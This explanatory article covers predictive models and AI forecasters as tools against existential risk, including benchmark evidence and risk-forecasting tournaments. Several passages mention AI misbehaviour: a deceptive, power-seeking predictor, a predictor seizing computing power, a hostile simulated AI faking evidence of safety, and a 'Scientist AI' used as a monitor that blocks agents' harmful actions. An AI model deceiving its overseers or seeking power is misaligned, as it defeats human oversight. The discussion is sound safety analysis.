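# Using predictive models to reduce existential risk beyond alignment research

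## What is a predictive model, and how could one reduce existential risk?

A predictive model is any system that takes in information about the world and returns probabilities of outcomes. Weather services, insurers and epidemiologists have used such models for decades. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Predictive models could reduce existential risk by helping people see a disaster coming, or see which of their options makes it less likely. Work on artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this idea, because AI systems may come to predict much better than people do, and a machine that only predicts looks safer than one that acts.

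Researchers have mostly discussed using predictive models to help produce AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Predictive models might also be used to advise governments on policy, warn of a pandemic or a war, show that a new AI system is too dangerous to deploy, help rival powers reach an agreement, speed up the development of protective technology, or earn money for safety work.

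A global catastrophe kills millions of people or more worldwide, but it isn't necessarily existential. Humanity may well recover, as it did from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions. This difference matters to forecasters because they can count past pandemics and world wars but have no past human extinctions to study. Researchers also use different minimum death tolls to define a global catastrophe, so a probability means little without the threshold used.

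### Narrow models and AI forecasters

The oldest predictive models are narrow. A simple epidemic model divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, and uses equations for the rate at which people move from one group to the next. Once the modeller has fitted those rates to early case counts, the equations give a range of future case counts. An orbit model starts from telescope measurements of an asteroid, computes many orbits that fit them, and gives the share that hit the Earth. Each model works because someone understood the process well enough to describe it in equations, and neither is useful outside that process, so an orbit model can't estimate the chance that a government will pay for a mission to deflect the asteroid.

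An AI forecaster can at least attempt that question. AI forecasters are present-day systems that estimate the probability of future events, usually with a language model, search tools and a fixed research procedure. The system typically receives a question with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. It then searches for news and comparable past cases and produces a probability, often by averaging several attempts. Researchers compare these probabilities with those of superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

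Human and machine forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If coups occurred in 5 of the last 100 country-years in a region, 5% is a sensible first estimate of the chance of a coup in one of its countries next year. The forecaster then adjusts that estimate in response to news.

Judging a model's probabilities takes many forecasts, since a single outcome can seldom show that a probability was wrong. One test is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 10% probability, for example, should happen about one time in ten. But calibration alone can be easy to achieve. A forecaster who gives the regional base rate for every country may be perfectly calibrated without showing which countries are at higher risk.

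The Brier score also rewards distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the same forecast scores 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so more confident forecasts improve the score on average only when the forecaster has grounds for the confidence.

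Exaggerating a forecast also worsens its expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.25 by stating 90%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome, which is a safe assumption for asteroids but much less safe for bank runs.

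### The pure predictor

Much of the theoretical literature concerns pure predictors, which are very capable AIs that aim only to predict accurately and take no other actions. No such system exists yet. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes one using a camera analogy from earlier work on how to get an AI to reveal what it has inferred. The predictor receives what a set of cameras has recorded and returns probabilities for what they will record next. To do this well, it needs an internal model of the world beyond the frame, because anything there could later affect what the cameras record. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which events become text on the internet and some of that text becomes training data.

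The authors also assumed that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never distorts an early answer to make later ones easier. Without that assumption, a system optimizing for overall accuracy might try to make the world more predictable, or to seize computing power to improve its predictions.

A user steers the predictor by conditioning, which means supplying an observation and asking what else is likely given it. For example, the user can specify that a researcher has started a project and ask what would be observed of the result a year later. The predictor can also infer earlier events from later ones. In the paper's example, news that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was already there yesterday.

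The first limit is that a user can condition only on what the cameras show, which can be misleading. If a thief takes a diamond and puts a screen displaying a picture of it in front of the lens, an accurate prediction of the footage still shows a diamond. The second is that the model makes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event given that another is observed. A decision-maker usually wants a causal forecast, the probability of an outcome if someone deliberately brings the other event about, and the two probabilities can differ greatly. Hubinger and his co-authors imagined telling a well-informed model that Hubinger had left the San Francisco Bay Area, where he grew up. The model might reasonably infer that there had been an earthquake, but paying Hubinger to leave would not cause one.

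Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that present language models are pure predictors, but they also listed other possibilities, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive, power-seeking agent. They were even less sure about models tuned with human ratings, and most of today's AI forecasters run on tuned models. Arguments about pure predictors therefore need further evidence before they can be applied to AI forecasters, and a good tournament score in 2026 does not show that a pure predictor would be safe.

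### The 2023 proposal and its short list of other uses

The authors mainly wanted to use a predictor for alignment research. A user would condition it on a world in which people had made progress on alignment without help from AI, then read what the researchers there had written. The authors concentrated on this use because they thought it contained the difficult parts of using a predictor safely. The main one is simulation risk, where a predictor asked about some world reproduces the output of a hostile AI that it predicts would exist there.

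Near its end, the paper spends about a page on other ways to lower existential risk from AI. The first is to use the predictor to warn developers. Before a company deploys an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability across most tasks), it could ask the predictor what the world will look like afterwards. According to the paper, a prediction of a good outcome shouldn't be trusted, because a hostile AI might fake the evidence, but a prediction of disaster probably could be trusted and might persuade the developers to stop.

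They also considered using short-range predictions to choose plans and arguments. If AGI was near, they regarded long-range questions as unsafe and questions about the next few days or a week as merely risky. Within that window, a predictor could search many possible arguments for those most likely to make other developers slow down, postpone a deployment or join forces. In a footnote that deserved more room, they warned that such a tool can also find persuasive arguments for false conclusions, so its users should first make sure that what they are arguing is true.

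The remaining suggestions were to use a predictor to advance science or make money. It might help to achieve whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) or molecular-scale manufacturing, though the authors admitted that it was "somewhat unclear" how to then use either to reduce the risk. It might also forecast technology in fields unrelated to AI, and its owners could use the large profits to fund safety work or hire researchers away from making AI more powerful.

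All of this assumes a very strong predictor and a single decisive intervention. The authors expected a more gradual process, in which people would use each generation of models for whatever it was capable of. Weaker models would be less persuasive, but it would be safer to ask them about the more distant future because they would arrive longer before any hostile superintelligence. They could therefore also help evaluate AI policy, including how best to delay AGI and how to get such policies adopted.

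These passages are suggestions that have not been tested by experiment, and they give little detail on how to carry them out. They also cover only danger from AI. They discuss pandemics only as a way predictors could be misused and don't mention asteroids, although narrow models are already used in practice in both fields.

### Hudson's division of labour, and the sceptics

Few people followed up on the paper. Rubi Hudson, one of its five co-authors, recalled in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) that reactions were mostly positive but there was little discussion, and that the rest of the co-authors had largely moved on to other things. Hudson partly blamed the paper's size, since it had to both establish a research area and defend a particular method within it.

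Hudson's own version is simpler. An agent that pursues goals has to search for plans, predict their results and evaluate those results. Hudson proposed giving the machine only the prediction. A human proposes a plan, the model predicts what would follow, and the human judges whether that would be good. The plan might be a policy for a company or a government, a way to win someone's cooperation, or the deployment of an AGI.

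This use demands much less of a model than extracting alignment research, which requires it to foresee scientific work that nobody has done. To help a human planner, a model only has to predict better than the human would, so the argument also applies to AI forecasters. Hudson claimed only modest benefits for the arrangement. It might not permanently reduce risk on its own, but it could give people more time and improve coordination. The human must still come up with plans and choose goals, which people often do badly. The model can't help if the planner never thinks of the right plan, and it will make a planner with poor goals better at achieving them.

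Hudson acknowledged that nobody had worked out in detail how to build predictions into decisions, and that accurate predictions can change the outcomes they concern. Perhaps the largest risk was that nobody would use the models this way. A developer with a superhuman predictor can turn it into an agent by adding software that generates actions and evaluates outcomes, and the agent would have far more commercial appeal.

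A commenter on *The Case for Predictive Models* criticised the original plan more strongly. The commenter argued that conditioning can beat ordinary training methods only if users really understand which imagined world they are asking about, and that it is hard to know what a model will infer from a given prompt. Users who simply try prompts until the output looks better are again optimising for what looks good, which was the problem with the ordinary methods. Models may also perform worse once they pick up signs that the text they are predicting comes from an AI. Finally, suppose that one generation of models, pushed to its limits by ordinary training, could speed up safety research tenfold. If careful conditioning gets less out of each model, its advocates would have to forgo that help and wait for a model perhaps two generations later, which would be smarter and therefore more dangerous.

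Hudson largely accepted these criticisms for current language models but expected the bigger models to arrive anyway, with problems that current ones do not show. In the same discussion, Hubinger wrote that he still thought about the 2023 ideas a good deal and considered them very relevant. He gave a predictor that predicts the output of a deceptive AI as an example of a problem that remained "huge and important".

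The objections apply mainly to extracting research from imagined worlds. They apply less to asking for the probability that a treaty collapses within the year, since that question is about the actual world and events will settle it. Hudson made a related point in the post, that one method uses odd hypotheticals but other uses of prediction can do without them. The worry about neglect has held up better than the worry about prompts. Within a year, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents.

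### Two later starting points

To change that course, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Mila institute in Montreal, and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and assigns probabilities to its explanations but pursues no goals in the world. It would have three uses: speeding up science, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping people build still more capable AI safely. The second use resembles the 2023 warning on a smaller scale. The system would estimate the probability of harm from each proposed action, rather than make one forecast before a deployment, and block actions whose probability of harm exceeds a set tolerance. The three uses don't include persuasion, policy advice or money-making, which make up much of the earlier list.

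The idea is still in development. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) offers a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the system, given assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are. The proof applies to a real system only if those assumptions hold for its training. *AI Safety* (2026) places the predictor inside a larger set of controls, which use explicit criteria to determine whether an action goes ahead, needs human approval or is replaced by a safer fallback.

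*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes tools that could come from systems much like those already in use. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, studies the transition to advanced AI and sorted the promising applications into three clusters. The first helps people understand their situation, and includes forecasting, fact-checking and help with philosophical questions. The second helps groups coordinate, through automated negotiation, treaty verification and monitoring that protects privacy. The third addresses particular dangers, with automated safety research, better information security, and screening and surveillance for pandemic pathogens.

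Forecasting is one of the nine tools, though some of the others also involve prediction. Forethought argued that forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects would give people time to prepare, and that a system with a strong enough track record could bring the expectations of rival parties closer together. The 2023 list has no close counterpart to this second benefit, in which both sides consult a source that each has reason to trust. In that list, the predictor helps one side find arguments that will persuade the other.

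Forethought argued mainly that markets will supply most useful tools eventually, but that during rapid progress a few months may decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to counter. Funders and developers can bring a chosen tool forward by collecting data, building tests of performance, improving the software around a model, directing computing power to it, or removing obstacles to its adoption. They can often do this without anyone's consent, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology may need wide agreement. Forethought thought that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already make such tools their focus, a judgement about priorities that is not based on any measured effect. It also recognised that the tools could do harm, for instance by helping a small group take and hold power.

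### What every use requires

A forecast does not reduce risk by itself. Every use described so far works only if five conditions are all met: the forecast is accurate, it predicts the right quantity, someone able to act believes it, they do so in time, and the process causes no larger harm. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, all five would be met about one time in three.

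Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to close the country's borders against a new pathogen. Its AI forecaster may have an excellent Brier score on elections and share prices, but that may be weak evidence of how well it can forecast an unprecedented disease. Even an accurate forecast could mislead the ministry if it answers the wrong question. Governments tend to close borders when an outbreak already looks bad, so the probability of a large epidemic given a closure may be high even if closures help. The ministry needs to know how likely a large epidemic would be if it chose to close the border and if it chose to keep it open. It also needs a forecast of infections rather than reported cases.

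Even if the analysts get all this right, the minister, who has the authority to act, must believe them before the pathogen crosses the border. There may be even less time to respond to dangers from AI. Hubinger and colleagues expected powerful predictive models to speed up the arrival of AGI, because developers would also use them to build more capable systems. The best forecasting tools might therefore arrive when little time remained to act on their forecasts.

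Using a predictor to reduce risk can also cause harm. A published forecast might start a panic. A predictor strong enough to describe a defence against a pathogen might also describe the pathogen, and the 2023 paper warns that states or terrorists could ask for weapon designs. It also notes that a careful team can't count on others who copy its work to be careful, since asking a reckless question is far easier than training a model. But refusing to use a predictor is risky too, because someone else may cause the catastrophe in the meantime, which the paper calls timeout risk. The harm from using a forecast has to be weighed against what would probably have happened without it, and estimating that requires a causal forecast.

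## How accurate are AI forecasters in 2026?

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best human ones at predicting whether a specific event will happen in the next few weeks or months. Superforecasters had a clear lead as recently as October 2025. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and from tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

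### How a leading system works

A language model can answer a forecasting question from its training alone, but the leading systems add several steps. Cassi AI built the system that led ForecastBench in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the system breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for recent material and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

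*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a comparable system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. The system keeps a short written record of a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The probability starts at 50%. At each step, a language model reads what it has found so far, revises the record and chooses its next action, such as searching the web, opening a page or downloading a data series. It submits a probability after at most ten steps. Many other systems instead add each search result to a text that can grow too long for the model to attend to.

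One of Murphy's examples is the question of whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the system first found that attempts to rename places usually fail, and lowered its forecast to 5%. It then found the American president's executive order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised the forecast to 65%. Several more searches were inconclusive. At the ninth step it found that WorldAtlas uses fixed images, which take years to update, and it submitted a final forecast of 28%, and the name did not appear by the deadline.

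Other runs on the same question followed different leads and ended much higher, so the system makes five independent attempts and averages the logarithms of their odds. If one run gives 90% (odds of 9 to 1) and another gives 50% (1 to 1), the combined odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, whereas a plain average would give 70%. When the runs disagree widely, the system also pulls the result towards 50%. Combining runs reduces the damage from a bad one, but it can't supply evidence that most of them missed. The average for WorldAtlas was 57%, which scores worse than always answering 50%.

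The last step is recalibration. If events that a system rates at 90% happen only 80% of the time, a curve fitted to its past forecasts can correct later ones. Murphy fits a partly separate correction for each source of questions, because a single curve can wrongly weaken confident forecasts from a source whose questions nearly all resolve the same way. The system also limits each run's answer to between 5% and 95% to reduce the penalty for a confident mistake. This is sensible in a tournament but would be a serious handicap in forecasting rare catastrophes.

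Murphy tested all this on questions whose outcomes were already known. Developers like this method because they can rerun old questions, and FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* attributes the company's high tournament rankings mostly to it. But a search can turn up the answer, so Murphy blocked pages from after the forecast date and had a second language model screen the results. An audit put the remaining leakage at about 1.5%.

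The test used 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025 and scored forecasts with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Murphy's system scored 73.3 and Cassi's scored 70.8. A baseline without a language model, which repeated the market price where one existed and otherwise gave the base rate, scored 69.9. Only Murphy's system beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. But Murphy ran his system after the outcomes were known, while Cassi had forecast the questions beforehand, so Murphy's lead needs confirmation on open questions.

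The extra procedure also helped some language models much more than others. It raised the score of Kimi K2.5, a cheap model that anyone can download, from 65.8 to 72.0, which is close to the best result. It made no significant difference to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench poses 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Because they concern the future, no model can have seen the answers in training. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later, and another asked whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and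 forecasting platforms. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. The two halves count equally towards a forecaster's overall score.

The Forecasting Research Institute lets developers on its tournament leaderboard use search tools, extra training and combinations of models. They also see the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. The institute adds a new system to the leaderboard after 50 days, when enough questions have usually resolved to give a fairly reliable score.

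The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in the round of 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data that has not been peer reviewed. No recent AI system has answered the same questions, and some rounds contain harder questions than others, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price, so a forecaster gains only by improving on that price.

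Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together. Suppose an older model answered the 2024 questions alongside the superforecasters and later questions alongside a newer model. The institute can then use the older model's results to compare the newer model with the superforecasters. Each intermediate link adds some error, and the comparison needs more links every year.

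### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. GPT-4.5, the best language model on the leaderboard, had 0.101, while GPT-4 from two years earlier had 0.131. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so the superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over that baseline and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. Several models had overtaken the median member of the public, who dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 points a year and would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

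AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. For each system, it calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. Among newer entries that had been scored only on dataset questions, 17 ranked above the superforecasters.

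A high p-value means that the test didn't detect a difference, which can happen with noisy data even when a difference exists. The institute acknowledged that its comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It concluded that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

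### Live contests on Metaculus

People and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, ahead of an AI from the start-up Preseen. In the summer contest, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

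With only about fifty questions, luck can easily determine the order of the leading entrants, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Still, some good forecasters have changed their minds about AI forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and says he now considers them close. He was working with Preseen by then, which gives him a stake in the matter.

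FutureEval, a separate Metaculus series, is a better test of whether bots match top human forecasters. Each season, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. It combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Spring Results* (Metaculus, 2026) gives the first five comparisons below, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the sixth.

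| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 95% interval −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

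The bots showed no clear progress against the Pros over the first four seasons, then almost caught up in spring. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027. The spring result also has a much narrower confidence interval than the previous result, although the number of questions was similar, which suggests the two teams' forecasts had become more alike.

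The best individual forecasters are still human. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. These rankings are noisier than the team comparison because they include more people and bots, so someone is more likely to be misplaced by luck. Averaging many bots is a poor substitute for averaging a few good ones, because weaker bots lower the team's score. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

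### Is the comparison with superforecasters fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied to the ForecastBench announcement within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objected first that the human baseline was old, since AI developers had been able to improve their systems for two years while the human scores stayed fixed. The superforecasters' published score is also misleading over time. Dominus found that it fell by 4.7 index points in four months without any change in their forecasts, because the scale moves with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

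The FutureEval results answer much of this objection, because they compare the Pros with current bots on current questions. Good Judgment cited Metaculus to support its position, noting that the Pros had led by a large margin in every quarterly contest. That was true of the results published by July, but the spring 2026 results, published in September, do not support it.

Good Judgment also complained that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in, and the company pointed to randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median, which cancels out some individual errors but doesn't let forecasters tell each other about facts they had missed. FutureEval also builds its human team by combining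 separate forecasts. Neither contest therefore shows that AI systems match a superforecasting team working together on one question for several weeks, which is the service a government would probably buy.

Good Judgment's third complaint was that the questions are too easy. Its two examples, both market questions, were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both depend heavily on readily available statistics, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. The Forecasting Research Institute regards market questions as the better test of judgement because they often concern novel, one-off events. But Dominus found that about half of them are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room for a good forecaster to stand out. The FutureEval questions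 cover a wide range of topics, including geopolitics, pandemics and nuclear risk. In spring 2026, the bots did slightly worse than the Pros on FutureEval's yes-or-no questions and slightly better on its numerical ones, although Metaculus warned that there were too few questions of each type to conclude much.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. No results from it appear to have come out by early December. Good Judgment doubted that another round of the same kind would fix the problem, and asked for a contest with continuous updating, varied question formats and time horizons, and topics nominated by decision-makers.

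### How much of the score comes from the market price?

A more awkward problem is that models can copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues reported this themselves and noted that copying works because prediction markets are accurate, but reveals little about the model's own ability. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't discuss copying again, and that nobody had established whether the new leaders were forecasting independently.

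Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than the market price, and that none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. By this measure, most AI forecasters would have scored better by submitting the market price as their forecast. The institute's own basic test models scored 51.5 index points on market questions when they weren't shown the price, barely more than the 50 for always answering 50%. When they were shown the price, they scored 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it.

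The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest to showing a real advantage over the market, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004 in separate tests. Dominus argued that separate tests were fair because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters than for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was at the top of the same leaderboard.

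Cassi's score of 76.6 is well above the 72.3 that a system would earn by copying the live market price on the day forecasts are due, so copying alone doesn't explain the result. Cassi's system might still be combining prices from several markets with other evidence. The superforecasters, who scored 75.6, also saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measures how much an AI's answer improves the forecast of someone who already knows the market price. Across 25 rounds and about 371,000 resolved forecasts, the average gain was about 0.001 nats of information, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by roughly 0.1% of its value. The gain did not grow between the 2023 and 2026 models. For superforecasters, it was about 0.09 nats, or roughly 9%.

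The contrast supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The human figure comes from one round with 56 market questions, and most of the AI forecasts come from the institute's standard test runs, which lack the elaborate research procedures of the leading systems. Outside entries with such procedures did modestly better, but Vaticinus treats that result as too fragile to rely on. The preprint is also unreviewed, and its authors build forecasting systems. It agrees with Dominus that plain language models add little to a market price, but it does not establish how much a system like Cassi's adds.

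Good Judgment cited a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, according to Good Judgment, superforecasters consistently gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's briefly fell below 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored best. But one correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of skill, because an overconfident forecaster would have scored just as well.

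How well AI systems forecast without a good market price is especially important for reducing existential risk, because there may be no such price for an unfamiliar pathogen or a secret military programme. AI systems do very well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which have no market price, but those questions come with long series of past figures. ForecastBench provides little evidence of how well the systems forecast when they have neither a market nor a data series.

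### How far the results reach

AI forecasters have proved accurate over short periods. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, and that these were skewed towards the shortest time horizons and towards dataset questions. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thought human judgement still had an edge in forecasting years ahead. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test that properly.

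Somebody else has also already written the questions in these contests, with exact deadlines and rules for deciding the answer. A government worried about a new weapon has to work out what to ask before it can use any forecaster. It may also want to know what would follow from each of its options, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that experts still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

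On questions where AI systems forecast as well as people, they are far cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A small organisation could therefore ask hundreds of questions and repeat them every day. For now, there is good evidence that AI forecasts are accurate mainly for well-defined yes-or-no questions that resolve within a few months.

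## Can forecasts of rare or distant catastrophes be trusted?

Most questions in forecasting contests are about events that have a fair chance of happening within months. An existential catastrophe is very unlikely in any one year, and much of the risk may lie decades ahead. Well-informed people's estimates of that risk differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell whose are better.

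### Why a good record says little about rare events

Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster's error could easily change how much a government spends on prevention, but it barely affects the Brier score. On average, a wrong forecast worsens the score by the square of the difference between the stated and true probabilities, which here is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench in October 2025 was 0.020, about 250 times as large, so someone could be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event and still win an ordinary forecasting contest.

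The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is more sensitive to such mistakes. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened scores −ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm and lower is better. If the disaster strikes, the forecaster who said 1% scores 4.6 and the rival scores 6.9. If it doesn't, the rival does very slightly better. Weighting these outcomes by their true probabilities gives the better forecaster an expected advantage each year of

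0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.014.

This is also the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of the better forecast. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 210 years to accumulate. Distinguishing a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01% with equally strong evidence takes about 2,100 years. The calculation also assumes that the years are independent, so that a disaster in one doesn't change the chance of a disaster in the next.

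If the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year, each year without one still slightly favours a rival forecast of 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that a whole century passes without a disaster, and the record would then favour the wrong forecast by about 2.5 to 1. If exactly one disaster happened during the century, the record would instead favour the correct forecast by about 4 to 1.

Asking many questions at once can test forecasts of rare events without a wait of many years. An AI forecaster could answer thousands of questions about unlikely events next month. If one forecaster gave each event a 1% chance and another gave each 0.1%, a few hundred independent questions would usually be enough to tell which was more accurate. But this would test skill on rare events that happen often enough somewhere to be counted, such as coups or dam failures, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting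 an engineered pandemic.

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. So anyone who checks an old forecast will find that humanity survived, and the forecaster who gave extinction the lowest probability will always have the best record, even if survival was mostly luck.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Discussion might bring informed people closer to agreement even if outcomes can't settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that compared forecasts and wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates. The institute offered money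 for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table shows median estimates for the period to 2100. The AI figures come from an analysis by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the pathogen figures from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Participants estimated the totals separately, and those figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

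| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The groups almost agreed on the probability of a natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity, but their estimates of extinction from engineered pathogens differed by a factor of a hundred. The size of that difference is uncertain because only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that the estimates reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of each danger.

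Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but easier if they were looking for support for what they already believed. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong, but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

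The format may also have prevented agreement. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the details. Another reader noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts were also not typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

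### What the first outcomes showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual participants did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat extending the trend.

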